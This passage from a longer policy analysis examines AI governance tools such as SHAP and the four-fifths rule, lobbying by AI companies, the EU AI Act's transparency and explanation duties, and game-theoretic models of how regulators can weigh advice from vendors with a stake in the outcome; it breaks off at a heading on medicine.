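Governments have put some of these methods into their own advice. Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed guidance and software from governments and international bodies in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They called these "AI governance tools", meaning tools for mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks to put trustworthy AI into practice. They examined 18 in depth and flagged seven for including measures that researchers had criticised.

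The three measures were SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule, a rough test that US agencies use for discrimination in hiring. If an employer's software advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 0.7 of the men's, which is below 0.8 and so counts as evidence of adverse impact. The official guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, and the head of the US employment discrimination agency called the rule just "a check" in June 2023. Programmers have still built the 0.8 threshold into fairness software used outside hiring and outside the United States. Kaye and Dixon also flagged three fairness tools by name, including IBM's AI Fairness 360.

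| Publisher and tool | What the reviewers flagged | Its place in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, bidding terms for public AI contracts | LIME | A possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank, data science handbook | Shapley values | A detailed workbook section |
| India, responsible AI paper | SHAP, LIME | A mention |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, fairness assessment method | SHAP, LIME, two fairness tools | Mentions, with a warning about explanation techniques |
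| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP runs inside the software |
| US Government Accountability Office, accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance |
| OECD, catalogue of tools and metrics | 15 entries | Listings |

VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes". Kaye and Dixon's table supports a weaker claim, because they counted any tool that mentioned such a fix. They even counted one from Singapore's monetary authority, which had cautioned that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias". AI Verify is a stronger example because it runs SHAP. Kaye and Dixon also report in the main text that six tools from national governments mention SHAP or LIME, but their table lists only four, plus two from international bodies.

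Twelve of the OECD's 15 entries involve Shapley values or LIME. At least two of these, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, divide credit among a model's training examples rather than the inputs to a decision, so criticism of SHAP does not automatically apply to them.

"Faulty" is also too strong for SHAP in general, since some versions did well in the FinRegLab study. Kaye and Dixon's stronger objection is that official advice seldom tells readers where a method works and where it fails. They cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant. Their sources included Rudin. Other critics of post-hoc methods have ties to companies. Tim Snider, the chief technology officer of PolyML, co-wrote the think-tank paper *Explainable AI Policy*, which calls for such explanations to be challenged.

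### Why governments borrow from vendors

Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that governments often ask the companies that build AI how to measure it. She did not want to exclude those companies, since they know how their systems work, but she did not want them "grading their own homework." IBM's fairness tool is free, so the company earned nothing directly when the Government Accountability Office mentioned it, but IBM also sells AI and had helped shape how officials would judge it. Pam Dixon complained to VentureBeat that governance tools may come without even a conflict-of-interest notice.

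Nvidia, which sells the chips that run most AI, contributed the case study *Explainable AI for credit risk management* to the UK government's website. The case study recommends "accelerated computing" to run SHAP at scale. Kaye and Dixon mention the amount of computation Shapley values require as one of the method's drawbacks. Because Nvidia sells chips, that computation gives it a reason to recommend the method. The case study may still be useful to a bank that has already decided to use SHAP, but it isn't evidence that a bank should use the method.

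Chile is on the list for mentioning LIME, but it has found a way to depend less on vendors. Under its purchasing guidance, public bodies should choose fairness metrics that suit the job before they settle the details with the vendor.

According to Kaye, the OECD acknowledged the problems and talked about better documentation. Its entry on SHAP has since become more flattering. In April 2024, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* described SHAP as assigning each feature an importance value, and carried a notice that the OECD had not vetted or endorsed the tools. By February 2026, the entry opened by calling SHAP "a theoretically sound approach" that divides a prediction "fairly" among the inputs. The mathematics supports this description only after someone has chosen a baseline.

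The OECD says that its catalogue is a place for users to share tools and that ChatGPT drafts some of the labels before a review. An official who finds a product there learns only that it exists. In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum was still asking the US government to support a repeatable way of testing governance tools.

### When the law creates the customers

New York City's law on hiring software took effect in July 2023. It requires an independent bias audit each year and makes employers publish a summary of the results. Koshiyama praised it to the Lords for having good standards on which metrics to use and what is acceptable. The city does specify which ratios an auditor must calculate, but it sets no threshold for an acceptable result.

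For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the results at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse figures may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law created less work for auditors than Koshiyama's remark suggested, and it gave the public very little information.

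These audits also don't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. A ratio of 0.9 shows that two groups advanced at similar rates, but the software could still be rejecting people from both groups for absurd reasons. An auditor could look for such reasons, but the law requires only the ratio.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers few companies, so auditors will have few clients, but each contract could be large. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a witness at the Lords session, had warned that costly testing would leave the field to those who could afford it. The Illinois law mostly avoids that problem because it covers only large developers.

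Audit firms will profit from the Illinois law, but the public may still be better off. Without outside auditors, people who want to know whether a developer kept its safety promises have to rely mainly on the developer. McDermid gave the Lords the example of independent crash tests, which led carmakers to compete for better ratings. A commercial auditor with access to a developer's records could find out whether the company ran the safety tests it described and reported the bad results along with the good. The auditor wouldn't need to understand the inside of a model to do this. If an auditor also certified that a model had no hidden tendency to deceive its users, the certificate would be worthless, because nobody yet has a method that could show this.

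## What do lobbying records show that public submissions do not?

A vendor knows that critics and rivals can read its comments on a rule or its testimony to a committee, but in private it can ask for different things. Lobbying laws in the United States and the EU require companies to disclose some information about these private conversations, and researchers can find other records of them. Most of these records reveal much less than a comment letter does.

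| Record | What it contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US quarterly lobbying report | Total spending, topics or bills, lobbyists' names, which chambers and agencies they contacted | What the company asked for, and why |
| EU transparency register | An organisation's estimate of its yearly lobbying costs, and the EU laws it follows | What it asked for |
| European Commission meeting lists | Date, participants and subject of senior officials' meetings with lobbyists | Papers the lobbyists handed over |
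| Documents released under freedom of information laws | Papers, emails and officials' notes | Whatever nobody wrote down, or officials withheld |
| Standards committee membership | Who sits on a committee, and for whom | Who proposed which wording |

### One quarterly report

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) estimates that the company spent $890,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2025, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Its four lobbyists contacted the Senate, the House of Representatives, the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Labor. The report's longest description of what they discussed is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

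The lobbying report doesn't name any bills or show whether OpenAI wanted a law passed or stopped. It gives only one total for the quarter, so readers can't tell how much of the money was spent on copyright and how much on safety rules.

A second *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently Anthropic's judging by the address, is more specific. It covers April to June 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying, according to Quartz (2026). The report lists 12 bills by number, including the Chip Security Act and a bill on military AI. But most of the bill entries end with the words "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", and an entry for "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" doesn't reveal what kind of oversight the company wanted.

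Neither report contains the word "interpretability" or "explainability". The lobbyists may have discussed the subject at length under "oversight" or "reliability", or never brought it up.

A researcher who wanted to know more about OpenAI's meetings could request documents from the Departments of Commerce and Labor under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest staff, so a researcher can't use it to get notes of what the lobbyists said in meetings with them.

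### What the spending figures measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the non-profit watchdog POGO calculates this from the companies' filings and puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the July to September quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

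These totals include a lot of lobbying on subjects other than AI rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta's first-quarter filing also covered privacy and encryption, while Nvidia lobbied on export controls. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in that quarter, a larger total that also includes lobbying on other subjects. POGO and Issue One both campaign against corporate influence on government, so they have reason to choose striking comparisons, but anyone can check their sums against the filings.

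The totals also don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation, because the filings record spending in support of a safety law the same way as spending against it. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

Election donations are much larger than lobbying spending. AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of those groups do not have to name their donors. A politician who won a seat because of such a group's support may know what the industry wants without hearing from a lobbyist.

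### A paper that OpenAI did not publish

One expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission figures registered in 2023. A list of meetings shows who met with officials, but to find out what they said, a journalist has to request the officials' notes and any papers the lobbyists left behind.

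*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in Time, used documents obtained this way. According to the Commission's notes, three OpenAI employees met its officials in June 2022 and worried that the planned AI Act would count general-purpose systems as "high-risk". That label would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI hadn't explained what good regulation would look like.

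Three months later OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment. It also wanted the law to exempt some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions for a person to check.

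None of these requests was a technical claim about interpretability, but the first mattered a great deal for it because the Act requires interpretable output only from high-risk systems. A developer whose model is not classified as high-risk never has to show whether it could meet that requirement.

Perrigo contrasted the white paper with OpenAI's public position. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he then toured world capitals calling for regulation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

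The contrast is real but weaker than it looks. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and before it released ChatGPT, and wanting licences for the most powerful models is consistent with thinking GPT-3 fairly harmless. Altman also criticised the Act in public and said OpenAI might leave Europe, though he later retracted that remark. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its views. But its public statements were much vaguer than the paper, and because the paper was unpublished, outsiders could not respond to it while lawmakers were still drafting the Act.

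### What the final Act requires

Perrigo compared the white paper with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Their developers have separate duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Act relies on labelling for much AI-generated content, as OpenAI had suggested. It also exempts some systems in sensitive areas such as hiring if they do only narrow or preparatory work that doesn't materially influence the decision.

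Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be interpretable to the organisations that use them. The supplier's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and of the decision's main elements. This right covers credit scoring but not most medical devices.

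A borrower who is refused a loan would ask the bank why, and the bank would need the vendor's help to answer. If the vendor built its loan-assessment tool on a general-purpose model, the duties in Article 13 fall on the vendor, which may know very little about how the model works. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for this division of duties, arguing that the heaviest should fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose. The division makes sense for questions about the tool's purpose, which the model's developer may not know, but it also gives the duty to answer questions about the inside of the model to the party least able to answer them.

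Companies did not get everything they wanted. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the right to an explanation that is now in Article 86. Parliament added such a right in June 2023, in the same version of the Act that OpenAI had reason to welcome.

### Who decides what "transparent enough" means?

Article 13 does not specify a method or a level of fidelity. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for such details. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers. For most high-risk systems, the company itself assesses whether it complies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the Act requires assessment by an outside body only for biometric identification.

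A committee's technical choice could therefore determine how useful the duty is in practice. Suppose the committee accepted a list of Shapley values as sufficient information for interpreting a credit score, without specifying the baseline. Any vendor with a SHAP tool could then declare compliance, even though a different baseline might change the main reason the tool gives for a refusal.

Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about such committees. Few charities or universities can afford to pay engineers to attend years of meetings, as companies can, and one European expert thought industry could end up over-represented. Another suggested that some companies might be delaying the work on purpose. A membership list could not confirm that suspicion, because it shows only who attended.

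### Lobbying for delay

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), described them as simplification that kept the law's main provisions. Member states gave final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, according to *Щось пішло не так* ("Something Went Wrong"), from the Ukrainian news site Економічна правда. These rules include Article 13, so a company selling credit models in the EU has 16 more months to comply with it.

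The postponement suits vendors, and some campaigners believe the Commission adopted the industry's language about "simplification". There was also a practical reason to postpone, since companies can't easily comply with a duty before its details are written. That reason would be much less convincing if companies had helped to make the standards late, but one expert's suspicion from early 2024 is not enough to show that they did.

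Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels time. The public side of this campaign is easy to follow, but finding out what companies told officials in private about whether they could explain their models would take another set of released documents.

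### What people close to the process say

Because so little of this is documented, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had observed it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and were mostly about US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts they approached worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

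Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means shaping which problems officials think about, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and "information management" in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned the status of technology executives and experts, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

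Information management mostly means withholding what officials would need to know. One expert cited OpenAI's decision to publish much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, which was Wagner's main worry about US rule-making. These experts thought AI companies gained more from withholding information than from sending too much of it.

The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more facts than anyone else and can always produce new ones. Arguments about interpretability can easily become fights of this kind. A legislator who wants borrowers who are refused loans to get the true reasons may end up debating baselines with a vendor's chief scientist, and she will probably lose even if her aim is sound. Yet she can't ignore the details, because a law written without them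 may require something impossible.

The study's sample was small and not random, and the researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers. They also set out to study harmful influence and left out cases where industry's advice improved a policy. Even so, most interviewees did not believe that the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They usually feared that the US would end up with weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that Andreessen Horowitz stressed to the Lords.

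### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a much bleaker conclusion from news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including bribery, lobbying and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 articles. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing the subject, and 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

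Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and left out any label they still couldn't agree on. This is a legitimate way to reach a final count, but the initial disagreement suggests that another team could get a rather different number from the same articles.

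Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The researchers had gathered their collection because it dealt with regulation and regulatory capture, so the Reuters stories are a better guide to ordinary reporting. The 3% figure probably reflects how little lobbying reaches the news, since the filings show a lot of it.

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments people used. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. The claim that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, which is closest to disputes over interpretability, was much rarer.

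The paper calls on policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency, but its method cannot support that conclusion. An article that reports a private meeting can add to the count even if the official ignored the company. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome, so the count is more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for measuring its effect. They also say openly that they want to help people resist the industry, so their count needs as much scrutiny as a vendor's would.

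### Did OpenAI capture the AI Act?

Carpenter warned that a rule that suits a firm does not by itself prove regulatory capture. Under the test he and Moss set out, an accuser also has to show intent, effect and a loss to the public interest.

The white paper is good evidence that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for itself, since it asked for them in writing. Its effect is harder to establish. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had made similar requests, and lawmakers could have had their own reasons for agreeing. Treating every general-purpose system as high-risk would have put a program that drafts birthday greetings under the same rules as one that ranks job applicants.

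Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends partly on which draft the final Act is compared with. The Act is weaker than wording in earlier drafts that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. But the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so OpenAI ended up with duties it would not have had under that proposal.

Anyone alleging regulatory capture would also have to say what the public interest required, and experts disagree about that. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about interpretability could argue that Article 13 should apply to every large language model. Since nobody can fully interpret these models, a strict reading would have kept them off the European market, and a loose one would have let developers comply through paperwork alone.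 The strict reading is defensible, but it is hard to call its absence proof of capture.

The documents show that a company privately asked for an outcome that suited it and then got much of what it asked for. Stronger evidence would be a paper in which a vendor told officials that nobody could explain its model while its own engineers were explaining it, and a draft that changed as a result.

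## How much can a regulator learn from an adviser with something to sell?

Officials can learn from a company even when they know it stands to gain from their decision. Since the early 1980s, economists have been working out how much they can learn. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two groups. In one, an adviser can withhold information but can't lie, because someone can verify what he discloses. In the other, which began with Crawford and Sobel, nobody can check what the adviser says.

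### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models what game theorists call cheap talk. An adviser knows the truth and a decision-maker doesn't. The adviser can send a true or false message without penalty, and the decision-maker then acts.

Imagine an agency that is deciding how much leeway to give lenders when they explain refusals by complex models. On its scale, 0 means a complete explanation every time and 1 means none at all. The right amount, t, depends on how hard the models are to explain. A vendor knows t, while the agency knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agency chooses y, the two sides suffer these losses:

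agency: (y − t)²

vendor: (y − t − b)²

The vendor agrees with the agency that harder models deserve more leeway, but it always wants more than the agency would give, by an amount b. The agency knows the vendor has this bias and knows its size.

The vendor can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose t is 0.40 and b is 0.05. If the agency believed whatever it heard, the vendor would report 0.45. If the agency subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the vendor would report 0.50. The vendor can always raise its report by whatever amount the agency subtracts.

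Vaguer reports can be credible. If the vendor reports only which of several ranges contains t, it can exaggerate only by naming a different range, which may bring more leeway than even the vendor wants. The agency's best choice is then the middle of the reported range. The borders must be set so that when t is exactly on a border, the vendor is equally happy with either report. Otherwise, it will lie when t is close to a border.

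Take a border at x, with a range of length L below it and a range of length M above it. The agency would choose one of the two midpoints, x − L/2 or x + M/2. The point halfway between them is x + (M − L)/4. The vendor's ideal is x + b, and it is indifferent only if its ideal is that halfway point, so

M = L + 4b

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives this rule with a diagram. With b = 0.05, three ranges have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. The lengths must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13 and the borders are near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would require 4L + 1.2 = 1, which makes L negative, so the vendor can credibly distinguish at most three ranges.

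| Vendor's report | Where the truth lies | Leeway the agency chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

When t is 0.40, the vendor wants the agency to choose 0.45. The agency would choose 0.30 after a report of "middle" and 0.73 after a report of "high". Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45, the vendor truthfully reports "middle". Without advice, the agency would choose 0.5 and be wrong by 0.25 on average. These crude reports reduce its average error to about 0.10. The lowest range is the narrowest, which gives some support to the common-sense rule that an admission against interest deserves more weight than a boast.

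With k ranges, the lengths add up to kL + 2k(k − 1)b, so L is positive only if the bias b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). For two ranges, the limit is 0.25. Once the bias reaches 0.25, nothing the vendor tells the agency is credible, even though the vendor and the agency still agree that harder models deserve more leeway.

The vendor in the model doesn't want unlimited leeway, perhaps because a scandal over false explanations would hurt its sales. A vendor that always preferred more leeway, whatever the truth, would be even less credible, because it would send whichever message brought the most. The MIT lecture compares this to an employer asking a job applicant whether she is a good worker. "Our explanations are accurate" is usually a similar claim, because almost any seller would like a regulator to believe it.

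Vendors also lose by not being believed. When b is 0.05, the vendor's average loss is about 0.018 with three ranges, but it would be only 0.0025 if the vendor could prove t every time. A vendor that doesn't yet know t therefore has a reason to want somebody to check its claims, though it may change its mind if t turns out to be low.

Three is also the maximum number of ranges. The model always has another equilibrium, in which the agency ignores the vendor, so the vendor has no reason to send anything informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, and the theorem still holds.

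### Advice that someone can check

A regulator can do much better if vendors can prove their claims. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies this case, building on an idea that goes back to work by Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose a vendor has tested the fidelity of its explanations, and the score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. It can publish the score, which an inspector can confirm, or stay silent. If the agency assumed that silent vendors scored 60 on average, vendors with 80 or 100 would publish. The remaining scores average 40, so a vendor with 60 would publish too. That leaves 20 and 40, which average 30, so a vendor with 40 would also publish. Only a vendor with 20 would stay silent, so the agency can infer that a silent vendor scored 20.

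A sceptical agency can therefore learn everything from one vendor, however biased, by assuming the worst about whatever the vendor leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that in such cases a decision-maker may not need competing advisers. But she has to reason strategically and know which facts matter and what the adviser wants.

### Why silence can still pay

The argument fails if the agency can't tell whether a vendor has any evidence. Jiang (2025) explains in *Disclosure models* that when investors are similarly unsure whether managers have news, they are somewhat suspicious of silence but give managers the benefit of the doubt, so managers with bad enough news can withhold it.

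Suppose three-quarters of vendors have a test score, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rest never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. In equilibrium, vendors with scores below a third stay silent. They make up a quarter of all vendors, as do the untested ones, so half of the silent vendors are hiding scores, which average about 0.17. The other half would average 0.5 if they ran the test. The agency's best estimate for any silent vendor is therefore a third, so a vendor that scored 0.05 gains a lot by staying silent.

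If only half of vendors had run the test, the best estimate for a vendor that stayed silent would be about 0.41. Vendors with something to hide therefore gain when officials believe that evidence is scarce. Rappoport (2025) describes a prosecutor with the same interest, who wants jurors whose beliefs about the available evidence make them least sceptical of what he presents. OpenAI told the Lords in 2023 that the measurement of risks from advanced models was "nascent". That was fair, but officials who accept it will also be less suspicious of a developer's silence.

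FICO's claim about people with thin credit files is different, because FICO said it had done the research but published no figures. Officials therefore know the figures exist. This theory implies that officials should assume the figures are unimpressive, unless publishing them would be expensive or give away trade secrets.

An official also has to recognize what a vendor hasn't told her. If she has never heard of baselines, she won't notice that a vendor's report on Shapley explanations omits the baseline. Before FinRegLab's study, she might have asked a vendor whether it used SHAP and received a true answer, but she would have had little reason to ask the more important question, whether the tool ignored the sign of each value.

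### When do rival advisers help?

An adviser's rival can ask questions that the official didn't think of. Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker needs less prior knowledge and strategic skill when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the encyclopaedia article *Paul Milgrom*, a contest between two parties leads even a naive decision-maker to the truth under three conditions. The parties must be equally well informed, both must have access to evidence that proves the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the full facts would support.

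Suppose a vendor of complex models publishes a flattering fidelity score and leaves out the baseline. A company that sells interpretable models would gain from a stricter rule, so it has a reason to rerun the test with another baseline and send the agency the result. An official there can then learn about the omission even if she knew nothing about baselines before. But if no one can check either company's claims, she may have two contradictory assertions and no way to choose between them.

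Another reason to want opposed advisers, given in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), is that a single neutral investigator may not look hard enough. Suppose an agency hires a consultant to search for evidence for and against a rule, and he earns a fee only if his findings move the agency either way. A search on either side has a 50% chance of finding something. If he searches one side, he earns the fee half the time. If he searches both, he still earns it only half the time, because he must find evidence on exactly one side. Evidence on both sides cancels out, and the agency does nothing. The second search takes effort without improving his chance of a fee. He has a reason to search both sides only if he can hide whatever weakens his case.

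Two advocates who each earn a fee only if the decision goes their way have a reason to search for evidence, because an advocate who never searches can't win. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) states the general result that two agents who each search for evidence for one cause can collect all the information at the lowest cost.

Regulators can't assume that they have two such advocates. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision-maker sets the advocates' rewards, whereas vendors pay for their own advocacy and perhaps nobody pays for the other side. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who spend money to gather public information. When gathering becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts, making mistakes about 15% of the time.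 Gathering information is more expensive for a consumer group that can't get access to a lender's AI model, so the agency should expect to hear more from the vendor.

Rivals may also share an interest in opposing a rule. FICO and Zest attack each other's credit models, but a rule that made every lender publish its model could hurt both, so neither would have much reason to send the agency evidence supporting it. Battaglini and Bénabou found in *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* that lobbyists who share information and coordinate their actions are equivalent to a single lobbyist. An agency may therefore learn little more from ten matching letters by members of a trade association than from one.

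Adding advisers can even leave the regulator worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is costly, because each adviser may disclose less when others are disclosing too. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, one adviser's openness can encourage the others to be more open.

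### What is an assertion worth?

Sometimes a regulator has nothing to go on except a vendor's word. Suppose half of all explanation tools give accurate reasons for refusals. Vendors claim accuracy for 95% of the accurate tools and for 80% of the inaccurate ones. Out of 200 tools, 95 accurate ones and 80 inaccurate ones come with the claim, so the chance that a claim is true is

95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%

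An official who began at 50% has learned almost nothing. If a penalty cut the share of inaccurate tools with the claim from 80% to 20%, the chance would be

95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%

The penalty changes neither the tools nor the vendors' self-interest, but it makes the claim much better evidence because fewer vendors make it falsely. Silence also becomes more informative. When a vendor makes no claim, the chance that its tool is accurate is 20% without the penalty and about 6% with it.

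These figures depend on what share of tools are accurate to begin with. If only one in ten were, a vendor's claim of accuracy would be true only about 35% of the time, even with the penalty. A harsh penalty might also silence vendors that are right but unsure. If it cut the share of vendors with accurate tools who say so from 95% to 60%, and half of all tools were accurate, as before, a claim would be true 75% of the time instead of 83%.

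The drop to 20% is an assumption, and a penalty will achieve it only if someone catches false claims often enough. Catching false explanations of a proprietary model usually requires access to the model. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico proposes an economic model in which a firm's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the firm behaved. A lender that checked its denial reasons every month could hand over its records cheaply, while one that never checked would have to forge them. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available.

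### The best of five tests

A vendor can mislead a regulator without saying anything false if it publishes only its best test result. Suppose it tests a tool five times and each score is pure chance, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The five scores divide that range into six gaps of equal average length, so the highest score is 5/6 on average, or about 0.83, even though the average across all tests is 0.5. The chance of a score above 0.8 is one in five for a single test but about two in three for the best of five.

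A penalty for false claims wouldn't prevent this, because the vendor did get the score it published. An official who knew about all five tests would see that luck alone should produce a published score of 0.83. If she thought there had been only one test, she would find the same score impressive. After 20 tests, the vendor could expect to publish about 0.95.

Sellers of explanation tools have many opportunities to select results in this way, because they can vary the baseline, the data and the test of fidelity. But the results of five tests of one tool are usually correlated, since a good tool tends to do well on all of them, so picking the best would inflate the result by less than in the example.

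A vendor can also influence the report of a study it commissions. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and has some chance of being able to influence the report. A higher chance of interference can leave the reader better off, because a sender whom readers distrust may have to commission a more informative study to persuade them.

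### Vendors who believe what they say

The advisers in Crawford and Sobel's model know the truth and choose what to reveal, but a real vendor may believe in a tool that doesn't work, especially if its engineers have spent years on the method and tested it mainly on their own data. Suppose that, of the 80 false claims in the earlier example, 60 came from vendors who believed them. A penalty for deliberate lies would remove at most the other 20, and the chance that a claim was true would rise only from 54% to about 61%. A penalty for any false claim, whatever the vendor believed, could do more, because vendors would have a reason to check their claims first.

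A vendor that sincerely believes in its product has a reason to welcome outside tests. Kartik and colleagues prove that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to their own view. The vendor should therefore expect a good independent test to move a doubtful official closer to its view. If it refuses one, the official has some reason to wonder how confident it is, though the vendor may also be worried about cost or trade secrets.

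The developer of a large language model may not know whether its methods would catch every kind of deception, so an official would be wrong to treat its silence on that question as proof that it is hiding bad news.

The basic models also simplify the regulator's position. They assume that she knows the size of the vendor's bias, deals with the vendor only once and can read everything it sends without effort. In practice she may have to guess the bias, and Wagner's work on US agencies shows how much effort the reading can take. Repeated dealings may help her, since a vendor that needs her approval again next year has a reputation to protect.

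She also has no stake in the answer, which is unrealistic for an official who has publicly backed a technology. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) ran an experiment in which people interpreted incomplete disclosures, some of which affected their self-image. Participants were significantly less sceptical than usual when scepticism would have led them to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical than usual when it would have led them to a flattering one.

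## How can regulators discount self-interested expertise?

An official who discounts a vendor's claim gives it less weight than if it came from someone with nothing to gain. Deciding how much less is the hard part. If she knew that vendors always exaggerated by a quarter, she could take a fifth off every figure they sent her. Medicine comes closest to having such a number, because researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with other studies.

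### What medicine has measured

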